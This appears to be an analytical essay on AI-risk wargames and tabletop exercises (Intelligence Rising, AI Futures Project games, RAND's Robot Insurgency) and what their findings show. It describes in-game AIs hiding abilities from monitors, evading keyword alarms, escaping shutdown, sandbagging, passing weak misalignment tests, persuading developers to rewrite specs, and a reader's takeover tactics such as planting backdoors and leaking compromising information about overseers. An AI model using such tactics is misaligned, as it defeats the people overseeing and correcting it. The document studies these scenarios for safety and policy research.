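The playtester also wanted to keep the AI's current level private. The other factions would then have to decide how much to spend on defence without knowing what they faced, as real governments might. But a real AI would have to hide its abilities from developers who were testing and monitoring it, and a rule that hides them automatically leaves that contest out of the game.

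Kokotajlo suggested a rule that would make it harder for the AI's players to keep their plans secret. Human overseers can read the AI's thoughts, so certain words would raise an alarm if the players said them aloud, and the list would grow during the game. The players would have to discuss an escape without mentioning it. A list of words can't recognise a suspicious conversation as a person could, but the rule would at least make it possible for the players to be caught.

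Neither device hides the AI's intentions. When a game has a table labelled "The AI", everyone knows who the villain is. Kokotajlo dealt with this in a second design, Summon Greater Player, which he illustrated with the strategy video game StarCraft. A player who builds a supercomputer brings a new player into the match, who may be "aligned", winning if the summoner wins, or "unaligned", winning only if everyone else loses. Building alignment research centres beforehand improves the odds that the new player is aligned. Only the new player knows which they are, and they would offer to help in either case, so the summoner has to watch them.

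#### Late entry and stronger players

In Summon Greater Player, the newcomer is also better than the other players, because they are chosen from a higher skill level. The newcomer starts with only the supercomputer and leaves the game if they lose every supercomputer they control. The summoner will be tempted to give the newcomer some units in return for help, and to station tanks nearby in case the newcomer betrays them. Kokotajlo expected many stories of newcomers who got around such precautions.

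Here the AI's insight is real, because the newcomer sees moves that the summoner missed, and no game master has to pretend that a plan was brilliant. But that insight is limited to StarCraft and to the skill of the best human player. *Playing Games Across the Superintelligence Divide*, a paper by Isaksen, Togelius, Lantz and Nealen, suggests that the gap between a superintelligence and people might resemble the gap between an expert and a novice, an adult and a child, or a human and an animal. Matchmaking can reproduce the gap between expert and novice, but not the one between human and animal. It would also be harder to arrange for a political crisis, because players aren't ranked by their skill at taking over the world.

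Kokotajlo pointed out another inaccuracy in Summon Greater Player, where losing to a human rival is as bad as losing to the newcomer. He thought almost any human victory would in reality be much better than a victory for an unaligned AI, so players who learned from the game might take too many risks to beat each other.

In the playtester's version of late entry, the AI team would mostly watch until the companies had built better models. This would let the AI enter once the other players were absorbed in their own rivalries. If the team could watch the other factions negotiate, it would know more about them without being any cleverer than the other players.

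Waiting can also make players lose interest. Gigi (2026), in *Why the Enemy Is the Hardest Role in a Wargame*, recalls running Hedgemony, a RAND wargame about military strategy, and noticing halfway through that the Red players were idle and yawning while Blue argued, even though Red had been in the game from the start. People who have almost nothing to do for the first half of a megagame may be too disengaged to play a superintelligence in the second.

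#### A crowd as the AI

A commenter on the playtester's proposals suggested letting an online audience play the AI, since they could work together and do far more than the players in the room. This is probably the closest a game can come to simulating an AI that runs many copies of itself. Hundreds of people could examine every faction at once, draft messages to all of them and check one another's plans.

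They would also need some way to choose among hundreds of suggestions before the round ended. A vote might favour the funniest plan over the best one, and a small committee would have the same limits as a small team. If the chat were public, any player with a phone could also read what the AI was about to do.

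## Intelligence Rising: players act as AI developers in a race

In Intelligence Rising, players run the governments and companies racing to build a very powerful AI. Nobody plays the AI itself, unlike in The Treacherous Turn and The Endgame. A dice roll near the end decides whether the AI is safe.

Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), at the University of Cambridge, came up with the game after a 2017 visit to Oxford, where he took part in a three-person role-play about the future of AI. That role-play "did not end well", according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising* page. He and his collaborators began with free-form games and gradually added rules. People in university courses, think tanks, insurers and AI companies have since played it.

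### How a game works

The standard version has four teams: the US government, the Chinese government, Google's parent company Alphabet, and the Chinese technology company Tencent. Some games have used Microsoft or Baidu, and Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* mentions teams playing OpenAI or DeepSeek. Each team usually has two or three people. A game has four to six rounds, each of which represents two years and takes about half an hour.

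Each team has scores for hard power (military force), soft power (influence), cyber power and budget. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the introductory slides for players, allows each team two actions a round, at least one of which must be public. A team can propose almost anything, such as lobbying Congress, hacking a rival or blockading Taiwan. It also assigns its AI researchers, called "talent", to projects, and can keep this research secret too. The teams negotiate first, then commit to their moves without knowing what the others have chosen. The facilitator, or game master, rules on all the moves at once and privately tells each team how its secret ones went.

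Most rulings involve six-sided dice, and a 5 or 6 counts as a success. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) explain in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* that, for research, a team rolls one die for each unit of talent on the project. If one success is enough, a team with one unit has a one-in-three chance and a team with four has about an 80 per cent chance, so players compete hard for researchers.

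Successful research moves a team up a technology tree. The top level has two kinds of "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. One is AGI, which in this game means a single system that pursues goals. The other is comprehensive AI services, a broad collection of systems that perform particular tasks.

A team wins by safely developing either of these, or by keeping one of its four scores at least three points above everyone else's for a full round. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero, or if any team develops transformative AI without sufficient safety measures.

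### Misalignment as a dice roll

Teams can improve the odds of a safe AI by researching safety technologies, but they can't guarantee it. Even when every team has kept to an agreement to go slowly, the facilitator typically still calls for a roll. Facilitators have differed somewhat in how they decide the degree of safety.

If several teams deploy transformative AI in the last round, each rolls separately, and one unsafe system is enough to cause a bad outcome. A race that ends in a tie is therefore more dangerous than one with a clear winner. If each team has an 80 per cent chance of success, the chance of a good outcome is 80 per cent when one team deploys, 64 per cent when two do, and about 51 per cent when three do.

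Intelligence Rising does not require anyone to play an AI. Avin and colleagues list the kinds of role that people took in over 30 early games. The list includes presidents, generals, company executives, campaigners and UN officials, but no AI system. The later four-team version has no AI role either.

A misaligned AI in Intelligence Rising therefore has no goals for players to discover and makes no moves. It cannot, for example, behave well during testing to win its developers' trust, or offer China a deal. Until someone rolls the dice, it is no different from a safe AI. The players are managing a risk, like engineers deciding whether to launch a rocket, rather than competing against the AI. The game therefore cannot show how an AI might take over or how people might detect it in time. The proportion of games that end in disaster mostly reflects odds that the designers and facilitators chose.

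Everyone at the table plays a human being, so no one has to play an alien mind. The players know that the AI they are building may be unsafe, and the game can show what they do with that knowledge.

### What the facilitators saw

The main evidence comes from *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025), which covers 43 games, with almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024. The three lead facilitators, Avin, Gruetzemacher and James Fox, each listed what they had learned. Alexander Saeri, who had not run any of the games, then led a session in which they grouped their answers into themes.

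Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) found that companies in the game usually raced each other. Company teams spent much of the negotiating time telling both governments how important AI safety was while, according to the study's preprint, "often deprioritizing it internally". They put most of their researchers into making AI more capable. As they approached transformative AI, they hurried to do the missing safety research, or tried to persuade governments and rivals to share the cost.

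In almost all the games, the facilitator explicitly gave the team about to deploy transformative AI the option to wait. No team delayed because of an imminent safety concern. Many of these players already knew about the risks, and at least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

Players sometimes agreed to pause before anyone reached AGI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that this often prevented a catastrophe, although they thought it perhaps less realistic. In almost every game, at least one team also championed AI safety, either because the players believed in it or because it was an easy way to gain soft power. Players were willing to make sacrifices for safety while AGI was distant, but not once it was within reach.

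Most teams secretly used underhand tactics while publicly criticising other teams' ethics. In one example, the team playing Microsoft signed a treaty against advancing AI before the safety research was complete, but kept advancing it in secret. Audits might have caught this, but players rarely prioritised them.

#### Races and blocs

The teams tended to divide along national lines. Players representing China and a Chinese company often spent most of the game at the same table planning their actions together, though nobody had told them to. American companies usually sided with the US government too, but they wanted something in return, such as favourable regulation, and were much more likely to act without the government's knowledge.

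Stealing AI secrets was among the most common moves, so a team that neglected cybersecurity could lead for years and lose its advantage in the last round. In quite a few games, the bloc in second place attacked the leader to prevent it from deploying transformative AI, and a few games ended in nuclear war. The second-place bloc sometimes attacked even when the leader had taken safety seriously, because it feared living permanently under a rival's values.

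Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop transformative AI jointly. When one did, the facilitator could secretly ask each party whether it would comply or cheat. Cheating was harder if the players had put more effort into verification. Usually at least one team with a lot of researchers cheated. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that a good outcome depends on building trust over years and on rigorous verification, since deals players drafted in the last few minutes usually failed.

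### How a careful company became a rogue lab

Gruetzemacher and three of the five players published accounts of one online game. One player ran Alphabet, and began by developing products and recruiting researchers. China demanded that Alphabet and the United States share their technology, saying that rapid progress in AI threatened world security. Under pressure from both governments, Alphabet moved towards safety research. It also spent soft power on advertising itself as a responsible company, hoping to attract more talent.

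The US team then negotiated the Singapore Agreement, named after the voice channel where the players had bargained. The US would police Alphabet, China would police Tencent, and all safety research would be public. But the agreement did not bind companies that nobody was playing, and the facilitator had them continue to improve their AI. Alphabet and Tencent used their influence to try to stop these other companies, but only partly succeeded. Alphabet's player began to worry that one of these other companies would reach transformative AI first.

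Meanwhile China had been secretly building up its cyber power, and was close to winning with a three-point lead. To prevent this, the US team told Alphabet that it would ignore any research into cyber weapons, which the agreement prohibited. Alphabet went further and researched human-level decision-making, which brought it within one step of AGI. Its player reasoned that Alphabet had the most talent and had done the most safety research, so if anyone was going to build transformative AI, it should be Alphabet.

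The player had wanted to do this in secret but didn't understand how secret actions worked, so everyone saw it. The US team had already used both of its actions and could not stop Alphabet. China attacked Alphabet's headquarters and servers. The US team tried to submit to Chinese rule to avoid disaster, but its dice roll failed, so it backed Alphabet's attempt at AGI instead. Alphabet had only one unit of talent left, and its roll also failed. The United States then launched nuclear weapons at China, but China survived. After years of safety checks, China successfully deployed comprehensive AI services and imposed communist rule on the world.

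Alphabet's player broke a safety agreement and took a risk with everyone's future, though nobody had told them to be reckless. Unlike a red cell, this player was only trying to behave as a large company would, and acted for reasons a real executive might find convincing. Other companies were going ahead anyway, and the government had hinted that it would not object. Even Alphabet's good safety record became an argument for taking the risk. One of the US players was disturbed afterwards by how easily they had gone along with it.

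Other parts of the story depended on who was playing. China's player, who had played before and expected the others to be kind and cooperative, had asked for the role partly to teach people in AI safety a lesson about trusting ruthless opponents. The same US player admitted to switching between imitating a real administration and playing an altruist who had infiltrated one. Gruetzemacher thought it unrealistic that Alphabet would openly violate the agreement.

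### How much the rules explain

The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it, interpreted what happened and co-wrote the study. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that this may have pushed the stories in particular directions. They had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games and relied largely on memory for the rest. They also give no counts for most of their findings, so it is unclear how many they mean by "quite a few games". The finding that no team delayed deployment is clearer, because a single counterexample would have refuted it.

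Some findings partly reflect the game's assumptions. The designers deliberately made companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early, so it is unsurprising that governments usually struggled to keep up. They also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, though they say real progress has since been closer to the game's pace than they had thought. Teams have to assign all their researchers every round, so they can choose safety projects but can't do less research.

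The victory rules probably matter most for the finding about deployment. A team that deploys in the last round may win, but if it waits, the session ends and it has won nothing. A real company could wait six months and still deploy later. The penalty for an unsafe AI also does little to deter a player who expects a rival to win, since that player would lose either way. The US player in the Singapore game noticed this and wanted a version in which everyone could win together.

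But the victory rules can't be the only reason players race. Before the designers formalised those rules, Avin and colleagues had already found that players almost always pursued more advanced AI, even when earlier advances had proved dangerous. Those early games still made teams compete for scarce researchers, so they do not show what people would do without any pressure to race.

The study had no control group, and adding one would help. The facilitators could give half the groups the usual rules and let the other half share a victory, or tell some groups that play would continue for several rounds after the first deployment. If company teams still refused to wait under the changed rules, the finding would be much stronger.

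The players' beliefs are another possible explanation. Someone who thinks that technology executives are hypocrites will play a hypocritical executive, and the facilitator will then record that companies neglect safety. Staff at AI companies played in four of the games, but the study does not report whether they behaved differently. The problem is more obvious with China, because most of the players were European or American and many were less comfortable playing Chinese roles. Players portrayed the Chinese government as at least as careful about AI safety as the American one, and running the games made the facilitators more willing to accept a Chinese victory, but the games are poor evidence about what Beijing would do.

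## The AI Futures Project exercises: an AI player whose goals are drawn by chance

In Intelligence Rising, a dice roll near the end decides whether the AI is safe. The AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, instead rolls at the beginning to decide the AI's goals, which one of the players then pursues for the rest of the game. This is a goal draw, in which the designers write a list of possible goals and dice or another random method selects from it.

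The exercise developed alongside *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the group published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI systems do more and more of the work of designing their successors, and superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. The outcome then depends largely on the US and Chinese governments. The scenario has two endings, one of them disastrous for humanity, and the exercise lets people explore other possible endings.

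### How a session runs

The standard game lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page. It begins in April 2027 of the scenario. An American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human. China has stolen the AI's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so it can run its own copy. Both countries are using the AI to speed up their research.

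The group chose the late start because it thinks April 2027 is the last point at which its scenario comes anywhere close to a robust prediction. Before then, it considers major government intervention unlikely and doubts that any company's security will be good enough to stop China from stealing model weights. Afterwards, it expects governments to consider extreme moves. Starting there spares players a period in which the designers expect few surprises, but it also keeps them from trying measures that had to begin earlier, such as protecting the weights before China stole them.

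Players take roles such as the US president, China or the head of the leading AI company, and try to act as that person or country would. Adler played the AI in a game with about a dozen people, including a president, his chief of staff and one man who represented the entire AI safety community. Each round took 30 minutes and covered a few months. The AI's abilities, including its ability to train more powerful AIs, grew every round at the pace set out in *AI 2027*.

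Other hosts have adapted the format. For its *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance moved the start to January 2028 and began with a somewhat weaker AI, comparable to a good remote employee. Turns also last about 30 minutes, and each covers one to three months. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays everyone whom no player represents and rules on contested actions, rolling dice if the outcome is truly uncertain. Parzival announced a Munich session, *AI Endgame Simulation Game (ai-2027 Tabletop Exercise)*, with faster turns, in which a month passes every ten minutes. Its roles included two kinds of AI, a future OpenAI model called o5 and a "decentralized AI agent ecosystem".

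### About 35 games and no tally

The AI Futures Project drew on more than a dozen exercises, with hundreds of participants, to write *AI 2027*. It had run about 35 by the time it appealed for funds later in 2025 (AI Futures Project, 2025). Participants have included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. Two people told the group that the game led them to change careers. The total number of exercises is probably higher now, and independent sessions like the one in Munich would add to it.

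The group has not published a tally of how these games ended and describes the outcomes only in general terms. Most games end with someone developing superintelligence. Cyberattacks happen every time, an invasion of Taiwan happens sometimes, and a few games have escalated to a third world war. The AI is sometimes misaligned and sometimes follows human intentions, but this mostly reflects chance, since dice decide its goals.

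The rules are hard to find too. The post *Help the AI 2027 Team Make an Online AGI Wargame* invited developers to work on a web version. One interested developer had found "precious little mechanical information" and asked whether anyone had written down what the exercise involved. Even a complete tally would be hard to interpret without the full list of goals and the odds of drawing each.

The remaining evidence is a handful of stories from people who played or organised the games. Some are only a paragraph long, and at least one is second-hand. People presumably told them because something surprising happened, so the stories are a poor guide to how the games usually go.

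### What the dice decide

The list includes aligned goals, misaligned goals and combinations of the two. Adler rolled an AI that wasn't evil but would preserve itself over doing what was right for humanity if it had to choose. Another group's AI started with a mixture that one participant considered optimistic. It wanted to follow its developer's written principles, but it also had a short-sighted habit of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended.

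The draw prevents the AI player from deciding in advance what kind of story the game will be. Someone who expects advanced AI to be treacherous may have to play a loyal one. The other players also face a realistic problem because, unlike players at The Endgame, they may not know whether the AI is on their side.

A roll still leaves the player to decide most of the AI's character. Adler's roll determined what the AI would do when its survival conflicted with humanity's interests, but he had to decide what it would do with its time if nobody threatened it and how much risk it would accept to avoid being switched off. Self-preservation is also a motive that any human player already understands.

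#### A good ending by luck

Two groups played an earlier version of the game, set in 2026, at The Curve, an AI conference held in November 2024. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter about AI, describes one group's game in *AI 92 Behind the Curve*. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit played the AIs. Mowshowitz played OpenAI, acting as he thought its chief executive, Sam Altman, would. Then a die roll settled a power struggle over the combined American AI project. Altman lost, and Mowshowitz had to play Elon Musk instead.

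The game ended well because the AIs had by chance been given goals close to what some AI researchers call coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. The humans had agreed on a pause by the end, but Mowshowitz thought it was too loose to work and that misaligned AIs would have prevented a stricter one. He thought misaligned AIs were far more likely in that situation, and that with them the game would have ended badly whatever else happened.

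The good ending is therefore almost no evidence that the humans made good decisions. A facilitator could learn more by asking the AI player afterwards what the AI would have done with a different roll, or by replaying the last two rounds with different goals for the AI. Either could show whether the humans' precautions worked or they survived only because the AI was friendly.

Mowshowitz learned more from how the players treated the AIs. The players all delegated decisions to the AIs, which only had to seem helpful and aligned and did not have to manipulate anybody. Any faction that refused to delegate would lose to one that delegated, unless everyone could agree to hold back. Mowshowitz had expected this pressure but found it stronger than he had realised. The result came from the choices of people playing people, so it did not depend on anyone imitating a superhuman mind. However, a player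 risks much less by delegating than a president would, and may be more willing to do it.

### Playing an AI that outgrows its player

On the *AI 2027* schedule, the AI soon becomes more intelligent than the person playing it, and Adler knew that his plans were not as good as a superintelligence's would be. The facilitator has to compensate for this gap, as with the growing powers proposed for The Endgame. If the player writes that the AI persuades someone to give it access to a network, the facilitator can decide that an AI at this stage of the schedule would have found the right words.

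The stolen weights complicate the role further, because at least two AIs now work for rival powers. A copy would presumably start with the same goals as the original, unless China retrained it. Two AIs with the same goals might have more in common with each other than with the governments running them. If they could communicate, they could make a deal at those governments' expense, so each government would have reason to watch for contact between the AIs as well as for human spies. But shared origins don't guarantee an alliance. In one game, the American AI was willing to sabotage China's AI progress.

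### "Plan A" and "Optimal China"

The organisers can also change how one of the human factions behaves. One participant played two games of this kind and saw opposite results.

The first game resembled the plan in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this plan but does not predict that it will happen. In the game, the US government was far more worried about AI, and far more competent, than the participant expects it to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily.

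In the second game, "Optimal China", the worried and competent government was China's. It would accept neither a catastrophe for humanity nor American dominance in AI. The AI companies, the safety community and Europe behaved as people expected they would in reality, and the AI player drew goals from the usual kind of list. This time the AIs won easily.

The participant explained the difference by what each government could do if talks failed. The United States was ahead, so without a deal it could try to win the race and accept some risk of an AI takeover. China would be much worse off without a deal, so it would agree to almost any pause that gave it a share of the future. When China proposed the pause, it had nothing to offer the United States, which was winning and did not care about the risk. Economic partners such as Brazil would not support China's proposal because they were afraid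 to oppose the United States. China could put all its resources into catching up in computing power, but the game began about nine months before superintelligence, too late for that to help much.

Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly by pushing hard for a deal early on, and he wanted to rerun the scenario to see whether a more aggressive China could win. The result may therefore partly reflect one team's caution. The facilitator, who usually plays any country without a player, also presumably decided that Brazil would refuse.

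The comparison suggests that American leadership made the difference but doesn't show it, because too many other things changed between the games, possibly including the AI's goals. A fairer test would give the AI the same goals in several games and change only which government was cautious. The point about bargaining power is stronger, because anyone can check the reasoning without relying on the game.

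#### Taking over by giving advice

The AIs in "Optimal China" gained power largely through persuasion, without needing to be superhumanly persuasive. Once AIs were capable enough, everyone who mattered strategically needed an AI adviser to avoid falling behind. The AIs could then use any conflict between humans to advance their own goals. For example, a president and a company chief who distrusted each other might both be getting advice from the same model.

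Persuasion can also undermine a safeguard that otherwise works. Developers write a specification, or spec, for how their models should behave. A misaligned AI that follows its spec and accepts correction from its developers might do little harm. But if it advises the people who write the spec, it can gradually persuade them to rewrite it to suit the AI's values, and so become dangerous while still obeying the spec.

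The AI in this game sought power eagerly but followed some ethical constraints. American companies tested it for misalignment and found nothing, because they mainly looked for outrageous behaviour that this AI would have avoided anyway. The participant knew of no good tests for power-seeking or persuasion, and thought the difficulty lay in building test environments where such behaviour could appear.

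The companies' tests were fictional, so their failure is not evidence about any real test. Their flaw was that a test that checks whether an AI will break a serious rule will pass an AI that can get what it wants within the rules. For each real test, a developer could ask whether the AI in "Optimal China" would have failed it.

#### Copies with different instructions

The usual assumption that copies of a model work together did not hold in "Optimal China". One of the AIs' goals was to follow the spec, and the players used OpenAI's real spec as a reference. The AI player gave priority to principles such as human rights, then to the system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a particular copy). Copies with different system prompts frequently came into conflict. During a power struggle inside an American AI company, it became important to know who physically controlled the computers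 and could write the prompt.

A reader of this account thought the game still had too few separate AIs. The reader argued that most of an AI's goals will probably come from its instructions, with training mainly setting limits, so the world would contain thousands or millions of equally intelligent AIs with different goals. Someone else who knew the game replied that it did include many small factions, but that computing power was very unevenly distributed. Copies working for OpenAI made up about 20 per cent of all AIs at first and slightly more than half at one point. The five largest factions controlled about 90 per cent of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people.

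Given those figures, one player can reasonably focus on a few large groups of AIs, but the figures are assumptions of the game. The public also had access to the most advanced AIs for part of the game. This did not change the outcome, but the same person thought it could have mattered if there had been a pause.

Military force also changed the balance of computing power. At one point, non-nuclear missiles destroyed data centres that held much of the world's stock of AI chips. Taiwan, which makes most new AI chips, became even more valuable because a month of its production was now larger relative to the surviving stock.

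### AIs that refused to build their successors

In one exercise, all the AIs were misaligned, but they still refused to begin a rapid cycle of self-improvement because they didn't think they could control the resulting superintelligences. An AI with unusual goals, like its human developers, faces the problem that a more capable successor might not share its goals.

It's unclear how far real AIs would reason this way. One objection is that they would face the same competitive pressure as people. An AI that refuses to build its successor may expect a rival company's AI to build one anyway. Developers will also favour AIs that are productive researchers, which may select for AIs that believe it is safe to continue. One reply is that people race partly because they are unsure whether the danger is real. As AIs get better at thinking, they should become surer whether it is, and better at coordinating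 with each other.

Another objection is that an AI only slightly more capable than people might find a way to align its successor, and would then have no reason to refuse to build it. But if a company had ordered the AI to make more powerful systems, the AI would still be choosing to delay doing so while it worked on alignment.

AIs in other games refused for different reasons. One American AI stopped contributing to more capable systems after the Trump administration took over the company that ran it, and demanded that the company put people the AI trusted in charge. In what may have been the same game, the AI wanted humanity to flourish, as its spec required, but did not trust the leadership to want the same. One participant thought that game was unrealistic because the starting mixture of goals was optimistic.

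In a second-hand account of one strange refusal, the Western AI was aligned, but the other players did not know that. Whenever the Western powers tried to find out what it could do, it announced that it was sandbagging, meaning deliberately performing below its ability. The other players were horrified and concluded that it was misaligned. After the game, the AI player explained that it had been "ensuring a smooth transition to a post-AGI world".

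These stories suggest that it is hard to judge an AI's goals from whether it cooperates. Misaligned AIs refused to build stronger systems because they feared losing control, and apparently well-meaning AIs refused because they distrusted the people in charge or wanted events to move more slowly. The refusals could have looked the same from outside. A government might mistake a helpful AI's refusal for hostility and shut it down, or mistake a misaligned AI's refusal for caution and trust it.

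This kind of misunderstanding is possible because the AI's goals are drawn by chance. If the AI were always misaligned, the players would always be right to be horrified.

### A worldwide shutdown that came too late

The players in one game in Washington included well-known AI thinkers and former government officials. The AI went rogue so conspicuously that nobody could deny the danger, and the players responded with an international shutdown, unplugging all the servers. Securing everything took a few months, and by then a very intelligent AI had escaped and was hiding on a few computers in different places.

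The players counted this as a defeat, but they based that on a discussion at the end and did not play out the rest. They largely agreed that the escaped AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone and expand its power through hacking, manipulation or a method that none of them could imagine. A sceptic could reply that a few computers are a weak base when the world is hunting for them. The game did show that well-informed people could accept the need for a shutdown and still have no means of completing it quickly.

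One participant noticed that by unplugging everything, the players had also removed the AIs that could have fought the rogue one. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has suggested that if developers learn to align AIs, the aligned ones should be able to compete for power as effectively as the rogue ones, so the larger side would have the advantage. The participant was uneasy about this because, to win, humans might have to hand over the whole war effort to AIs acting faster than any human could follow, and keep building stronger ones in case another rogue AI was hiding.

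The timing of a pause or shutdown seems to matter in these games. In the "Plan A" game, a pause led by the US government before the AIs took control was enough. At The Curve, a late and loose pause would have failed if the AIs had been hostile. In Washington, the shutdown came after the AI had gone rogue, and the players thought the shutdown had failed. The pattern is plausible, but it comes from only three games with different players, and the AI at The Curve had goals that were close to ideal.

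### Who produced each result

The table separates the players' choices from the designers' assumptions and the facilitator's rulings, as far as the accounts allow. Some entries are inferences, because players rarely mention which events the facilitator decided.

| Result | What the players chose | What the designers assumed | What dice, rulings or discussion settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good ending at The Curve | Delegating to the AIs | The pace of AI progress | The AIs' friendly goals |
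| Human victory in the "Plan A" game | How to negotiate the pause | An unusually competent and worried US government | Probably whether the pause held |
| AI victory in "Optimal China" | The AIs' strategy and China's caution | About nine months until superintelligence | Probably whether the persuasion worked |
| Refusal to build successors | The refusal and the reason for it | That control over a successor is uncertain | The AIs' misaligned goals |
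| Defeat after the Washington shutdown | Unplugging every AI | An AI that could soon surpass people | That the escaped AI would win |

The players' choices are probably the most informative part, particularly if they surprised the organisers. For example, misaligned AIs were played as afraid of their successors without any rule requiring it. But a choice shows only how one person understood a role. Mowshowitz, who played OpenAI, thought Altman wouldn't have given alignment more attention, so he didn't either. He gave the alignment team roughly what it insisted on, and thought this was generous to Altman. When he tried to raise concerns with the president, the woman playing Trump was busy with geopolitics and never replied. Mowshowitz enjoyed the realism, but it was realistic only if the two of them were right about Altman and Trump.

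Players with other backgrounds might act differently. Mowshowitz had heard that the one game played by people somewhat like national security officials was "rather hopeful in key ways", and he wanted to know whether that would happen again. The group planned several games for senior officials in Washington in May 2025, which could have helped answer his question. Without published results, though, outsiders can't compare them with the games played by AI researchers.

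#### How persuasive the AI is

Mowshowitz found that assumptions about when the AI gained certain abilities, above all superhuman persuasiveness, had a large effect on the game. If the AI becomes this persuasive early, it can influence the people deciding whether to pause, but later they may have already decided. The participant in "Optimal China" was not sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as those in these games.

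Mowshowitz thought there was much room to improve on the best human persuaders, and found it absurd that some people he met at The Curve doubted this. He argued that an AI could begin by imitating those persuaders, then notice every signal the listener gave, think for as long as it needed between sentences, and rehearse the conversation with simulated people. It would also never make a mistake out of anger. He accepted that it was fair to ask how early this ability would appear compared with other abilities, and noted that his own arguments had failed to persuade anyone.

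The exercise can't settle this disagreement, because whether the AI can persuade a minister in the second round depends on whether the facilitator agrees with Mowshowitz or with the doubters. The observation about delegation is less affected by this problem, since the players at The Curve trusted the AIs without any special persuasion.

#### Accuracy and improvisation

The participant who compared this exercise with The Endgame wanted more accurate rulings in both. With a dozen people submitting plans every half hour, a facilitator has only a few minutes to consider each one. More time would help a facilitator judge, for example, how long an inspection takes, but it would help less in judging whether a superintelligence could hide from one, since no expert knows the answer.

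The group planned a web version with no human facilitator. Language models could play the other characters, and the group eventually wanted millions of people to take part. Playing that many games could finally produce a tally of outcomes, but it would not remove the models' biases.

#### Strategies that nobody tried

Early games informed the *AI 2027* scenario, which then supplied the starting point and pace for later games. If a later game unfolds much as the scenario does, this may be because the players started from its assumptions, and many of them had read it.

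Omissions can also pass from one to the other. In one ending of the scenario, a company catches its misaligned AI, Agent-4, and a committee locks the shared memory that its copies use. A reader asked why Agent-4, which was in charge of the company's cybersecurity, had not anticipated this. It could have planted a backdoor in the network beforehand, let a competitor steal its weights in what looked like an ordinary security failure, or leaked embarrassing information about the committee members who worried most about safety.

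Kokotajlo called this the best objection the group had received. He thought the strategies were plausible but was not convinced that they carried as little risk for the AI as the reader supposed. He said none of them had come up in the group's wargames, perhaps because the players lacked imagination. Because those wargames helped shape the scenario, this omission may partly explain why Agent-4 never planted a backdoor.

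## RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises: a rogue AI that nobody plays

RAND, an American policy research organisation, used a scripted adversary in its Robot Insurgency exercises, whereas in the AI Futures Project's exercises a player decides how the AI pursues a goal set by a dice roll. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs held over two months from spring 2025.

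RAND developed the format, called "The Day After", in the early 1990s. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) used it to survey the Washington policy community's views on the spread of nuclear weapons. More than 200 people took part in exercises about four nuclear crises. Participants in a Day After exercise face a crisis and its aftermath, then go back to before the crisis to ask what preparations would have helped. According to the blog post *Pre-mortems and the Day After Game* (2009), this last step distinguishes the format from other crisis exercises.

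Smith and colleagues expect US policy on AGI to develop through crises, because they think AGI's effects are too uncertain for the government to deal with mainly by making policy in advance. They use the AI version to learn what officials would look for in a crisis and fail to find.

### Two hours, two turns

Each session simulates a meeting of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the US president on security. A session can have ten to 16 participants, who need no preparation. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and runs the meeting. The role-play is light, so someone playing the Treasury secretary, for example, represents the Treasury's interests but can depart from them and doesn't have to imitate the real secretary.

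In each turn, an expert briefs the group and answers questions. The participants then discuss their aims and the options their fictional staff have prepared, and recommend a course of action to the president. After the second turn, the facilitator asks them to reconsider their first-turn advice. Some groups also discuss what the government could have done beforehand. Notetakers record the discussion throughout.

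The four groups had different mixtures of people:

| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

Everyone in the fourth group had worked in government, compared with one of the 12 people in the third. So when all four groups agreed, it was not just because they had the same background. But the third group probably knew much less about what the government could do in a week.

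### From an unknown attacker to a rogue AI

The scenario begins in late 2025 or early 2026 with a massive cyberattack on autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles. Intelligence reports describe similar attacks around the world, but nobody knows who is responsible. The group has to decide how to respond. Its options include military action against suspected states and shutting down digital systems.

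The second turn is set a week later. The government has confirmed that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents, which are spreading through digital systems worldwide and have begun taking over factories. They are undermining economies and armed forces "without known motives", and they do not communicate.

In all four runs, the participants spent part of the first turn discussing who was to blame, because their response depended on the answer. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also stop China from moving elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks before the AI spread further.

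The United States could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time. A group that mobilised in the first turn would have had to ask China for help a week later. Waiting was also difficult, because participants feared further attacks and said the uncertainty would push them to act more aggressively.

They therefore looked for "no-regret" measures, which would make sense whoever was responsible:

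- strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military assets, such as command and communications systems
- isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised
- preparing to disable dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles

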